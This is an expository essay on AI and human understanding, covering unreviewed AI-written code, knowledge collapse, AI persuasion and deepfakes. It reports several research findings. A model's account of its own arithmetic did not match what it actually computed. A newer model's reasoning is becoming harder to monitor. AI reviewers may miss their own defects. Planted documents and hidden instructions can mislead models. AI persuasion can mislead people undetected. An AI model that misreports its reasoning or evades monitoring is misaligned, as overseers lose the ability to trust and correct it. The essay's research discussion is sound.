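Engineers could take FirstEnergy's alarm software apart and find out why it had stopped. The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain (2019) was concerned with systems that nobody can explain even while they work well. In *Intellectual Debt*, he used the title phrase for what people take on when they use an answer that works and put off finding out why. The mechanism of modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, is unknown according to its leaflet. Chemists discovered aspirin in 1897, but an explanation of how it works came only in 1995. Zittrain thought that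 only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because its mechanism was unexplained. He worried about machine learning because it extends the practice of finding answers first and explanations later from drug discovery to almost every field.

One danger is that nobody can predict how an unexplained system will handle an unusual case. Students at MIT altered a photograph of a cat in ways people could not see, and Google's image recogniser classified it with complete confidence as guacamole. They also painted a plastic turtle so that the recogniser classified it as a rifle from every angle. Nobody could have foreseen these errors from the recogniser's good record on ordinary pictures. A theory of how the recogniser worked would have helped with correction, the last step of sense-making, because people could then see when events stopped fitting the theory.

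Debts also compound when one system's output becomes another's input. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen heard that the cheapest copy of an unremarkable used book about flies was on sale at Amazon for more than $1.7 million. Two sellers were evidently setting prices by formula. Seller A charged 0.9983 times seller B's price, to be slightly cheaper. Seller B charged 1.27059 times seller A's price, presumably because B did not have the book and planned to buy A's copy if an order came in. Each full round of adjustments therefore multiplied the price by

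0.9983 × 1.27059 ≈ 1.268,

or a rise of about 27 per cent. A book that started at $50 would pass $1.7 million after 44 rounds. Both formulas were sensible, and neither seller had made a mistake that anyone could have found by inspecting one formula alone.

The checking needed to catch such interactions grows much faster than the number of systems. Zittrain used drugs as an example. Ten drugs make 45 possible pairs and a hundred make 4,950, and the number of larger combinations grows exponentially. Doctors often discover a bad interaction only after the drugs are on the market.

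Zittrain's examples of compounding don't fully support his argument. He admitted that the booksellers' software surely involved no sophisticated machine learning, and Eisen worked out what was happening with simple arithmetic once he looked. The example shows that sensible parts can produce an absurd whole, but in this case the gap in understanding was easy to close. Zittrain's claim that thousands of interacting learning systems would be much less predictable was plausible, but it was a forecast.

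Zittrain also worried about who would explain answers that work. Companies hold much of the data and may be satisfied without a theory, while the academics who would want to find one cannot see where it is needed. He proposed a public "balance sheet" of intellectual debt, which would record where people rely on unexplained answers. Companies would deposit widely used data and algorithms with a third party so that researchers could study the riskiest cases first. For example, they would study a program that makes health recommendations before one that invents pizza toppings.

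### Code that nobody has read

Large programs were hard to understand long before AI wrote any of them. Banks still process trillions of dollars with software in COBOL, a language from the 1960s that most universities no longer teach. But a person wrote each line of those older programs and usually knew what it was for, which is no longer true of most new code at some companies.

*When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic in June 2026, reports that the company's model Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code being added to Anthropic's own software as of May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, so someone who had spent an hour a day checking colleagues' code would now need eight hours at the same reading speed. Anthropic sells Claude and has an interest in impressive numbers, though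 it cautioned that counting lines almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. A reviewer still has to read a line whether or not it was worth writing. The company expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot keep up with what Claude produces. One employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies what happened to code review at a mid-sized software company after its chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their output within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed software changes that a colleague normally checks before they are adopted. By April 2026 the company labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as AI-authored. There were 3.1 times as many pull requests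 as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. The median change had also grown from 35 lines to 61. Each reviewer may therefore have had three or four times as many lines to check, although medians are only a rough guide to the total.

The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent. Combining these shares with the growth in volume gives an approximate count for every 100 pull requests in early 2025:

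| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| With any human review | 89 | 211 |
| With a written human comment | 39 | 65 |
| With no human review | 11 | 99 |

People were reviewing more code than before, but the amount that no human reviewed had grown ninefold. Automated reviewers checked that code instead, and the share of pull requests they reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

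The code did not obviously get worse. Developers undid changes at about the same rate as before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues count this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that their measures miss outages, hidden defects and code that is hard to maintain. The company was also unusually well suited to using AI, with no limit on spending and many new projects.

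A team can ship software that works without knowing why it works. Code review spreads knowledge as well as catching defects, because a colleague who reads a change learns how that part of the program behaves and may be able to repair it when its author is away. An automated reviewer might catch the same defects without anyone learning how the code works. Some of the people who approved changes without comment may have read them carefully, but we can't tell from the records how many did.

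A reviewer who trusts the author too much may not check the work at all. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment on checking drafts, in which the reviewers seem to have been language models working from instructions rather than people. The instructions sometimes put the drafter's error rate at 3 per cent when it was 30. In 29 of 40 such reviews, the reviewer looked nothing up, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5 per cent of cases. When the instructions gave the true rate, every reviewer looked something up and no wrong figure got through. Across the experiment, reviewers always corrected the error when they looked up a line that exposed it. Too much trust saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but lost an average of 135 minutes later. People may behave differently, but the same arithmetic would apply to them.

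### The division-of-labour objection

Nobody has ever understood a whole power grid. A computer model of the eastern North American grid at the time of the blackout included more than 6,000 generators, 55,000 lines and transformers, and 40,000 connection points. An economy is even more complicated. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that prices let people coordinate even though each person knows only a small part of the economy. If civilisation has always run on partial knowledge, a programmer who hasn't read most of her company's code is in the same position as everyone else.

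Division of labour lets people run a system that nobody fully understands, because somebody understands each part, other people can reach that person, and the answer arrives in time to use. It stops being enough when nobody can find out what they need to know while it still matters.

On 14 August 2003, most of the knowledge existed but was split among different people, and nobody put it together soon enough. FirstEnergy's computer staff knew that the servers had failed, and AEP knew that a line had cut out. MISO's engineers spent about 20 minutes trying to make their model work with a line wrongly marked as in service, until somebody phoned the neighbouring coordinator to ask about it. Failures like this have fairly ordinary remedies, such as backup displays and rules about who calls whom, and the industry adopted some of them.

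Division of labour fails earlier with a trained model, because there may be no specialist who understands how it works. Zittrain observed that even the people who built Google's image recogniser did not know how it got a given picture right.

AI-written code is a less extreme case. A program is readable text, so a competent engineer can work out what any part of it does, given time. But she may not have enough time if she first has to do this during an emergency. In 2012 the Royal Bank of Scotland applied a routine update to its payment software, and millions of customers could not withdraw money or pay bills. One man spent a weekend in jail because he couldn't pay his bail. People had written the software and could still explain it, but the company took days to find out what had gone wrong and repair the data.

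Managers could measure this directly by breaking a component in a rehearsal, timing how long the staff take to explain the fault, and comparing that with how long the business can run without the component. He and colleagues more modestly recommend that companies set targets for the depth of human review and track which code people no longer examine. Neither would show how much a company's staff need to understand before code goes live, which He and colleagues call an open question.

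### Explanations from AI

AI may also shorten the time it takes to find out why a system is failing. Anthropic describes an incident in which a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of its model-training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the machines and very little else. In about two hours, Claude traced the crashes to an obscure debugging setting, reproduced them reliably and confirmed a fix, which would normally have taken two or three days. This is one favourable example chosen by the company, but it is the kind of help that FirstEnergy's operators lacked. The engineer could also test the explanation herself by changing the setting and seeing whether the jobs still crashed.

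Explanations that nobody can test are less useful. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how one of the company's models added 36 and 59. The model combined a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit. When they asked it how it had got the answer, its response was a fluent description of the school method of carrying the one, which did not match the calculation they had traced.

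This kind of tracing is part of interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a trained model. It could reduce some of the intellectual debt that Zittrain described, because it does not rely on a model's description of itself. So far researchers have mostly explained, with considerable effort, particular behaviours in particular models, and companies keep replacing the models. People who supervise AI also read the reasoning a model produces before its answer, but in September 2026 OpenAI said its newest model's reasoning was becoming harder to monitor.

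Automated reviewers raise a similar difficulty. Anthropic has Claude check every proposed change to the company's code, and estimates that such checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. But the company says human engineers wrote the code that contained those bugs, so the estimate is little guide to how well Claude catches its own mistakes. Wherever AI supervises AI, it matters whether the reviewer misses the same defects as the author. Suppose each overlooks one defect in ten. If they do so independently, one in a hundred gets past both, but if they overlook the same defects, one in ten does.

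People can trust a system they don't understand if they have tested it enough. *Counting the Bandages* suggests that a company should stop reviewing a particular kind of task only after about 3/*q* audits have found no errors, where *q* is the highest acceptable error rate. For an error rate of 1 per cent that means 300 clean audits, because a system that failed 1 per cent of the time would pass 300 in a row only about 5 per cent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Regulators approve drugs whose mechanism nobody knows in roughly this way, and for routine work it may be enough. But the audits cover only the kind of task sampled, and offer no assurance about the unusual cases in which unexplained systems are most likely to go wrong. The company also needs people who can recognise errors.

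## How a society can stop replenishing its shared knowledge

Engineers who can spot errors in an AI's code learned much of what they know from other engineers, often strangers who had posted a solution online. An engineer who gets the same answer privately from an AI may have nothing to post. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a mathematical model of what could happen if a whole society worked this way. In the worst outcome, called knowledge collapse, shared general knowledge vanishes because people have stopped learning.

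The working paper is purely theoretical, and the collapse happens only under certain conditions. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, shared a Nobel Prize in 2024 for earlier work on institutions, and the paper spread quickly. The economist Dani Rodrik is among those who have taken it up. Kallel and El Louadi (2026) report in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* that within days people on social media were presenting the working paper as mathematical proof that AI will destroy human knowledge.

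### Why good advice reduces learning

In the model, a good decision takes two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge, such as what a bond is or how a disease works, is useful to everyone. Context-specific knowledge, such as a patient's symptoms or an investor's tolerance for risk, concerns one case. The two are complements, so each is worth more when combined with the other. A doctor who observes every symptom but doesn't understand the disease may be unable to treat it. Acemoglu and colleagues assume an extreme case, in which context-specific knowledge is worth nothing without general knowledge.

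People often acquire both kinds at once. An engineer who diagnoses a rare bug gets her own system working again, which is why she made the effort. She also learns something about the software that could help thousands of others, who would get nearly all the benefit if she wrote it up. Economists call this benefit to others an externality. Because nobody pays her for it, she puts less effort into learning than would be best for society, even without AI.

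Agentic AI, which advises or acts on one person's behalf, supplies the context-specific part. If it fixes the engineer's bug, she has less reason to investigate, and no one learns the general lesson. Her choice is reasonable, since she gets a good result for less work.

To turn this into mathematics, the model has people predict two numbers in each period, one that is the same for everybody and one that is personal. A prediction counts as right if it falls within one unit of the truth. The stock of general knowledge, X, is the precision with which people know the common number (one divided by the variance of their error). It changes from one period, t, to the next according to

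1/X(t+1) = 1/(X(t) + λG·E(t)) + Σ²

E(t) is the community's total learning effort, and λG is the amount of general knowledge that each unit of effort produces. The sum X(t) + λG·E(t) is the old stock of knowledge plus what people have just learned. Σ² is how much the world changes between periods, as new diseases appear or banks invent new products. Even a perfect record of what people know today would gradually go out of date, so a society has to keep learning to maintain that stock.

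Each person chooses her own effort, e, so that the cost of the last bit of effort equals its benefit to her:

e^(α−1) = ΔX·λI·G(X)·g(Y), where Y = 1/σ² + λI·e + τA

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| α | How steeply the cost of effort rises (always more than 1) |
| ΔX | The extra value of getting both predictions right; a single symbol, not a change in X |
| λI | How much a unit of effort teaches a person about her own case |
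| G(X) | The chance that her general prediction is right |
| Y | The precision of everything she knows about her own case |
| g(Y) | How much a little more precision raises her chance of a correct personal prediction |
| σ² | How much personal circumstances vary, so that 1/σ² is what she knows before learning anything |
| τA | The precision of the AI's advice |

The right-hand side is the benefit of more effort, which makes her personal prediction more likely to be right. G(X) appears there because this helps only if her general prediction is right too. If the AI's advice raises Y from 1 to 4, her chance of a correct personal prediction rises from 68 to 95 per cent, and the gain from a little more precision falls by about nine-tenths, so she has much less reason to work things out for herself.

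### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, and effort is fixed from outside instead of being chosen. Suppose Σ² = 0.1 and the community's effort adds λG·E = 5 in every period. X then settles at 5, because 1/(5 + 5) + 0.1 = 1/5. The chance of a correct general prediction is

G(X) = 2Φ(√X) − 1,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. At X = 5 this comes to about 97 per cent.

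If everybody stops learning, the equation reduces to 1/X(t+1) = 1/X(t) + 0.1, and the stock runs down:

| Periods without learning | X | Chance of a correct general prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 97% |
| 3 | 2 | 84% |
| 8 | 1 | 68% |
| 20 | 0.45 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 25% |

A partial loss of effort does far less damage. If effort falls by nine-tenths and stays there, X settles at 2, and people still get 84 per cent of general predictions right. General knowledge vanishes only if effort keeps falling.

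### The tipping point

In the full model, effort keeps falling under some conditions because people respond to the level of general knowledge, X. When X declines, so does G(X), and people benefit less from learning about their own case. They then learn less, and general knowledge declines further.

Whether this spiral ends in collapse depends on the elasticity of effort, here 1/(α−1), which is roughly the percentage by which people cut their effort when the reward for it falls by 1 per cent. The critical value is 4. When the stock of knowledge, X, is close to zero, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to X², and the effort people choose is proportional to X raised to half the elasticity. If the elasticity is below 4, people choose more effort than is needed, so even a tiny stock grows back to a single positive level. More accurate AI lowers that level, but no finite accuracy brings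 it to zero.

With an elasticity above 4 and AI that isn't too accurate, there are two stable states, one with plenty of general knowledge and one with none. Between them is a tipping point. A society above it recovers from small losses, while one below it eventually loses all its general knowledge. As AI becomes more accurate, the tipping point rises and the level of knowledge in the high state falls, until the two meet. Beyond that accuracy, general knowledge falls to zero wherever it started. A slight improvement in AI could therefore cause a very large loss of knowledge, although the loss would take many periods.

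Acemoglu and colleagues judge these outcomes by welfare, meaning the value of people's decisions minus the burden of their effort. More accurate advice can raise welfare up to a point, beyond which the harm from lost learning outweighs the benefit of the advice. In a full collapse, everyone still has excellent personal advice but can't benefit from it, and welfare is no higher than if people had no information at all. The model doesn't include deaths, and Acemoglu and colleagues make no claim about extinction.

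### Pooling, caps and synthetic data

Better pooling of human knowledge is the only remedy that always raises welfare in the model. If more people share what they learn, the same individual effort produces a larger common stock, which makes learning more worthwhile. The MIT Stone Center, which issued the paper, gives public forums, professional networks and open repositories as examples in its summary, *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026). But the gains diminish, and in very large communities each tenfold increase in the number of people sharing raises the AI accuracy at which collapse becomes inevitable by only about the same amount.

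The other remedy is to limit the AI. A regulator would first temporarily ban personal recommendations, so that people had to learn for themselves and could rebuild the stock of general knowledge. The regulator would then allow the AI back with a permanent cap on its accuracy, which could be enforced by adding random noise to the advice. A society that still had enough general knowledge could skip the ban. Neither step could save a society that had fallen below the tipping point that exists even without AI, because its people would go on learning too little with the AI switched off.

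A cap would also have to be fairly precise. In a very large community, the best accuracy is 1/α times the threshold at which collapse becomes inevitable. Two stable states exist only when α is below 1.25, so the best accuracy is more than 80 per cent of that threshold. A regulator who overestimated the best accuracy by a quarter would set the cap above the threshold and cause a collapse.

If AI can produce new general knowledge by itself, knowledge can no longer end up at zero. Acemoglu and colleagues treat such "synthetic data" as a fixed amount added to λG·E each period. They think it most plausible where a computer can check the result, as in games and formal proofs. In the worked example, synthetic data worth only a tenth of the original human contribution would keep X at 2 if nobody learned anything again. More accurate personal advice would still lower the stock of knowledge, but not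 to zero.

### Objections to the model

Kallel and El Louadi make five criticisms, and the most damaging is that nobody has measured the elasticity of effort. A stable collapse requires an elasticity above 4, which means that if the reward for learning halved, people would cut their effort by more than fifteen-sixteenths. Doctors and lawyers probably wouldn't cut back that much, because they could lose their licences, be sued or damage their reputations. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves give medical training as an example of an institution that keeps effort up. Effort might be much more elastic where nobody checks what people know. Collapse could therefore be a danger in some fields and not in others, but the model cannot show this because everyone in it is identical.

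Kallel and El Louadi also object that AI already produces general knowledge, citing AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. The synthetic-data version of the model partly addresses this objection, but it holds the AI's contribution fixed. If that contribution grows as the AI improves, as Kallel and El Louadi allow, better AI could leave people with more general knowledge. AI could also make it easier to turn a private fix into a public write-up, which would raise λG. The equations don't determine which effect is larger.

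Kallel and El Louadi admit that their version of the theory is a simplification. In it, the AI's advice gets worse as general knowledge shrinks, which they treat as the model's most distinctive prediction. In the original equations, τA is constant and the advice stays accurate to the end. Years of reliable AI advice would therefore count against their version but not against the original.

Their third objection is that the model has fixed categories of knowledge, so it includes the loss of existing expertise but not the appearance of new kinds, such as skill in judging what an AI produces. This is fair, though it leaves open whether the new skills would make up for the lost ones. They also make a historical version of the calculator objection, pointing to false alarms that go back to Socrates' warning in Plato's *Phaedrus* that writing would make people forgetful. They acknowledge the usual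 reply, that AI can do the reasoning itself. Another difference is that the old warnings were largely about weakening minds, while people in the model learn less only because they gain less from learning.

Their last criticism is that a cap on AI accuracy would be hard to impose. No company wants to make its own product worse, countries that lead in AI would resist an international limit, and accuracy is hard to define. These are strong reasons to prefer better pooling of knowledge, which a country or a profession can begin by itself, but they are not evidence for or against a collapse.

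In the newsletter essay *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Hollis Robbins objects that the model has no overlapping generations. Everyone in it lives for one period and learns only for private gain. Real societies have older people whose main work is to pass on what they know, and an AI that gives good personal advice does not remove their reasons for doing so. Robbins compares them to the grandmothers who, according to some anthropologists, made long human childhoods possible by providing for the young. In the model, they would have the same mathematical effect as synthetic data. They would add knowledge even when learners make no effort, so zero shared knowledge would no longer be a steady state.

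This is a good objection to the idea of total collapse. It is less reassuring over several generations if later experts have less chance to learn and so less to pass on, as in the worry Bainbridge reported about plant operators.

Total collapse also depends on the assumption that personal advice is worthless without general knowledge, but someone can follow a good recipe without knowing any chemistry. If knowledge of one's own case were worth even a little by itself, people would keep learning a little at X = 0, and their effort would start to rebuild the stock of general knowledge. People might also go back to learning when advice fails. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) models people who copy an AI's answer and can relearn the matter for themselves if it fails. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, by contrast, a decline in general knowledge discourages learning.

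General knowledge therefore falls to zero only if learning effort is very elastic, advice is useless by itself, and private learning is the only source of general knowledge. The milder conclusion, that accurate AI leaves a society with less general knowledge than it would otherwise have, requires only that people learn general and specific things together, that AI replaces some of that learning, and that AI adds too little general knowledge to make up for the loss.

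### Stack Overflow

*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) tests for this milder effect on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers publicly answer one another's questions. Posts fell from about 60,000 a week to 40,000 in the six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Weekly posts had already been falling by about 7,000 a year. To separate ChatGPT's effect from that trend, the paper compares Stack Overflow with Russian and Chinese equivalents, whose users had difficulty getting ChatGPT, and with two mathematics sites, because ChatGPT was still weak at mathematics.

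Relative to those sites, posting of questions and answers combined fell by 15 per cent on average over the six months and was down about 25 per cent at the end. Questions alone fell by an average of 10 per cent, which was not quite statistically significant. The true effect may well be larger than 25 per cent, since some people on the comparison sites were also using ChatGPT. Readers' votes on the posts hardly changed, and both experienced users and relative beginners posted less, so the site was losing more than trivial questions.

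*The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tracks the site until November 2025. By then, the number of questions about 30 programming languages was about 80 per cent below the level expected from the earlier trend. This figure is a less reliable measure of AI's effect because the study had no comparison group, so it includes the effects of anything else that changed over the three years.

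The questions also became harder. Among Python questions, the share that Han and colleagues classed as basic fell from an average of 33 per cent to about 7, while the advanced share rose from 15 per cent to 54. They conclude that easy, well-documented knowledge is eroding first and that more complex knowledge persists. But the number of advanced questions may also have fallen, because far fewer questions were asked overall. For every 100 questions that the old trend predicted, about 20 appeared. If the Python shares apply to all 30 languages, around 11 of those 20 were advanced, compared with about 15 of the 100 predicted. The classification is also uncertain, because a language model did it and the researchers checked its work against only 124 questions, those on which four human judges had agreed out of the 324 they reviewed.

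Fewer questions do not necessarily mean less knowledge. As Kallel and El Louadi point out, programmers may be reasoning as much as ever in private chats and company wikis. *Coding Alone?*, a study of the code-sharing site GitHub, found that the link between a person's output and their participation in public exchange had weakened, but it leaves open whether the exchange has moved elsewhere. If it has moved to private chats, other programmers can't read them. An AI company might learn from these chats and pass the lessons on through its model, which would be a kind of pooling, but the company would own the collection.

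### Wikipedia

The evidence from Wikipedia is weaker. In *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, write its own versions of 2,206 popular and fairly new Wikipedia articles. If ChatGPT was replacing Wikipedia, people should have lost interest mainly in the articles ChatGPT could imitate well.

After ChatGPT's release, the articles it imitated well got about 29,000 fewer views a month during their first six months, relative to the articles it imitated badly. They also got about seven fewer edits a month, a difference that could be due to chance. Activity on the well-imitated articles had hardly changed, and most of the gap came from growth in the others. Acemoglu and Ozdaglar, who also co-wrote this study, later cited it in the knowledge-collapse paper as evidence that people were both reading and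 writing less where ChatGPT is a good substitute. The result for edits is too uncertain to support the claim about writing. The MIT Stone Center more accurately calls the evidence from both sites "suggestive".

*Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (2024) compared 12 language editions of Wikipedia, six from countries where ChatGPT was available and six from countries where it wasn't. Readership may have grown less where people could use ChatGPT, but there was no evidence of an effect on edits or on the number of editors. So far, ChatGPT does not seem to have reduced the editing that replenishes Wikipedia, though an average over a whole edition could hide losses on particular articles.

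None of these studies measures the elasticity that collapse depends on, because a programmer can post less without learning less. Kallel and El Louadi propose comparing teams or firms that adopt AI at different times and counting their members' public contributions before and after. They warn that this would measure contributions rather than effort, and only in the short run. Professional norms that keep people learning might take much longer to weaken.

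## How the information people reason from becomes unreliable

A society that keeps its experts, and keeps them learning, can still go wrong if the evidence that reaches them is bad. At Three Mile Island, for example, the operators drew a reasonable conclusion from a misleading indicator light. AI can produce misleading evidence on any subject for millions of people at once, and sometimes it does so because someone is using it to deceive them.

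*AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper et al., 2026), a paper by 30 researchers, identifies three main ways AI could damage a society's ability to form accurate beliefs. It can persuade and manipulate people, lead them to hand over their thinking, and trap people and machines in feedback loops where each learns from the other's output. The paper presents evidence for each and argues that they probably amplify one another. For example, a voter who is used to asking a chatbot what to believe may be easier for a chatbot to manipulate. What she then posts online may help train the next model, leaving the next voter with fewer dissenting views to check its answers against. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) treats asking a chatbot what to believe as riskier than ordinary cognitive offloading, because the person hands over the forming of a belief as well as a task.

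### AI against skilled persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest direct test of AI against expert persuaders, a set of four experiments with 18,978 analysed text conversations and 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a human or an AI who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and participants were not told whether their partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

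The AI systems, which included models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, raised agreement by about 13 points more than the control conversation did. Every group of people did worse:

| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
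| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues themselves, spent about eight hours on paid research, and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three of them came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. After this coaching, they still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

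The AI's lead disappeared when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as the debaters. A debater's reply averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the unrestricted AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the restricted version made 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness. The volume of information probably explains the AI's advantage, but this isn't proven, because the 89 per cent figure comes from a correlation between group averages and the restrictions changed more than the number of claims.

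The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People also seemed largely unable to tell when a partner was misinforming them. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with their feeling that the partner had lied or made things up. This matters more for sense-making than the AI's victory over the debaters. The fact that nobody can answer an argument is usually some evidence that it is right, but much weaker evidence when a machine can argue equally well for either side. Accuracy then depends on the people who build and deploy the AI, as Hackenburg and colleagues point out.

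In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI brought in an extra 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers an extra 6.6 pence. The canvassers had to work in writing, so they might have done better in person.

Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations was also undetectable after about four and a half months. One conversation evidently changes few minds permanently. Most participants had several conversations, but within each experiment these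 were on different issues, and the researchers leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect. The participants had also agreed to a long chat with a stranger for pay, and a political campaign would struggle to get that much attention.

Rival campaigns might both use AI and partly cancel each other out. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that even then, the companies that supply the models could favor one side by choosing which positions the models can be used to argue for.

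### Believing fakes and dismissing what is real

People can misjudge a video, recording or document by believing a fake or by dismissing something genuine. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called the advantage that dishonest people gain when genuine evidence is dismissed the "liar's dividend". For example, a politician caught on tape can claim that the tape is fake. Telling people to be more suspicious leads them to believe fewer fakes but also to dismiss more genuine evidence, unless they also get better at telling fake from genuine.

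*Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) combined the results of 56 papers and found that people correctly told fake material from real about 55.5 per cent of the time, which was not reliably better than guessing. Most of the fakes were made with older software than people face now, so accuracy has probably not improved on its own.

When people are this poor at spotting fakes, they reject the most real evidence when fakes are rare. Suppose that one video in 100 is fake and that a viewer is right 55 per cent of the time about fake and genuine videos alike. Among 10,000 videos, she will correctly reject 55 fakes and wrongly reject 4,455 genuine ones, so nearly 99 per cent of the videos she rejects are genuine. Actual viewers don't judge every video in isolation, and they may do better when they know who published it.

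Politicians do seem able to benefit from this kind of doubt in some cases. *The Liar's Dividend*, by Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno, reports five survey experiments in which more than 15,000 American adults learned of real political scandals. Politicians who falsely called the story misinformation gained support when people had read about the scandal, but not when they had seen it on video. The experiments predate today's more convincing AI video. If people trusted video because they thought it was hard to fake, that trust may be weakening.

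People could lose trust in information generally just because checking it takes too much effort. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (2026) describes an "epistemic flood", in which plausible material becomes much easier to produce than to check. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) predicts that people who find checking too difficult will give up trying to learn what is true, which it calls epistemic learned helplessness. But they might instead rely on a few sources they know, and a newspaper with a reputation to protect could become more valuable as anonymous material multiplies.

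The number of fakes in circulation is therefore a poor measure of the harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proposes looking at how unreliable information affects coordination and response, especially in an emergency. A thousand fake celebrity photographs may have no effect, but one false evacuation order could lead a town to ignore a real one. In terms of the four steps of sense-making, the residents would have noticed the real warning but explained it away.

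Attackers can deceive people indirectly by misleading the AI models they use. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) reports that current models remain highly vulnerable to misleading data planted in the collections they search and to malicious instructions hidden in the pages they read. One planted document could reach many users as a confident answer in the model's own words, without the strange web address or bad grammar that might have made them suspicious.

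### One turn of the feedback loop

Information can get worse without anyone lying. A language model learns from human writing and tends to reproduce its most common patterns. People who read the model's answers repeat some of its wording and adopt some of its judgements. Developers then train the next model on new text, including what those people wrote and what the model wrote for them. If unusual ideas become slightly rarer at each step, the next model learns from a narrower range of ideas.

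Getting information from chatbots instead of search engines already concentrates influence in a few models. *AI as Part of Self* (2026) contrasts a search engine, which lists competing sources, with a chatbot, which combines them into one answer. Search engine users had to compare the sources themselves, but they could see that the sources disagreed. When millions of people get their summaries from the same few models, they may all miss the same information.

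Some evidence supports the second step. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (Yakura et al., 2024) found that words ChatGPT uses unusually often, such as "delve" and "meticulous", became more common in academic talks and podcasts after ChatGPT was released. But some speakers were presumably reading from scripts that ChatGPT had helped to write, and a change in vocabulary does not show that anybody's opinions have changed.

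*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) comes closer to showing a change in judgement. In one experiment, people saw groups of faces and said whether they looked happier or sadder on average. They chose "sad" 53 per cent of the time, compared with an unbiased rate of 50 per cent. An algorithm trained on their answers chose "sad" 65 per cent of the time, and new participants who worked with it became more inclined to choose "sad". The experiment demonstrated most of the feedback loop, but only on a simple laboratory task.

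The third step can also do damage by itself. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models largely on the output of earlier ones. Rare patterns disappeared first and quality then declined, a process called model collapse. But Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in the same year that collapse did not occur if developers kept the original human data and added the synthetic data to it. Developers can also filter what they collect, so AI text on the web does not automatically cause collapse.

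A loop could do harm without ever producing a false statement. *Technohybridism* (2026) argues that recursive AI language may narrow the concepts people use to formulate their beliefs, leaving fewer perspectives from which to criticise an accepted view. If everyone in a crew has learned to think of a "10:00 fire", the crew has one fewer way to notice that the fire is something else. The paper supports this claim with philosophical argument, and none of the experiments above followed a complete loop through a real society.

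### A model of decline

In the absence of such data, some researchers have used mathematics. Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, describe the loop with three quantities that affect one another over time:

dH/dt = a(1 − u) − buH + r_H

dQ/dt = cH − dA + r_Q

dM/dt = eQ − fS + r_M

H is people's cognitive capacity, Q is the quality of the available data, and M is the capability of the AI models. The share of thinking that people hand over, u, runs from 0 to 1. A is AI-made content, and S is the synthetic noise it adds to training. In the simulation, both rise in proportion to u and M. The three r terms are outside help, such as education, careful selection of data and technical innovation. The remaining letters are fixed rates.

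The first equation shows what kind of result to expect. Human capacity stops changing when

H = (a(1 − u) + r_H) / (bu).

If a and b are equal and there is no outside help, H settles at 3 when people hand over a quarter of their thinking, 1 when they hand over half, and one-third when they hand over three-quarters. More education raises all these levels. Less human capacity then leads to worse data, which holds back the models.

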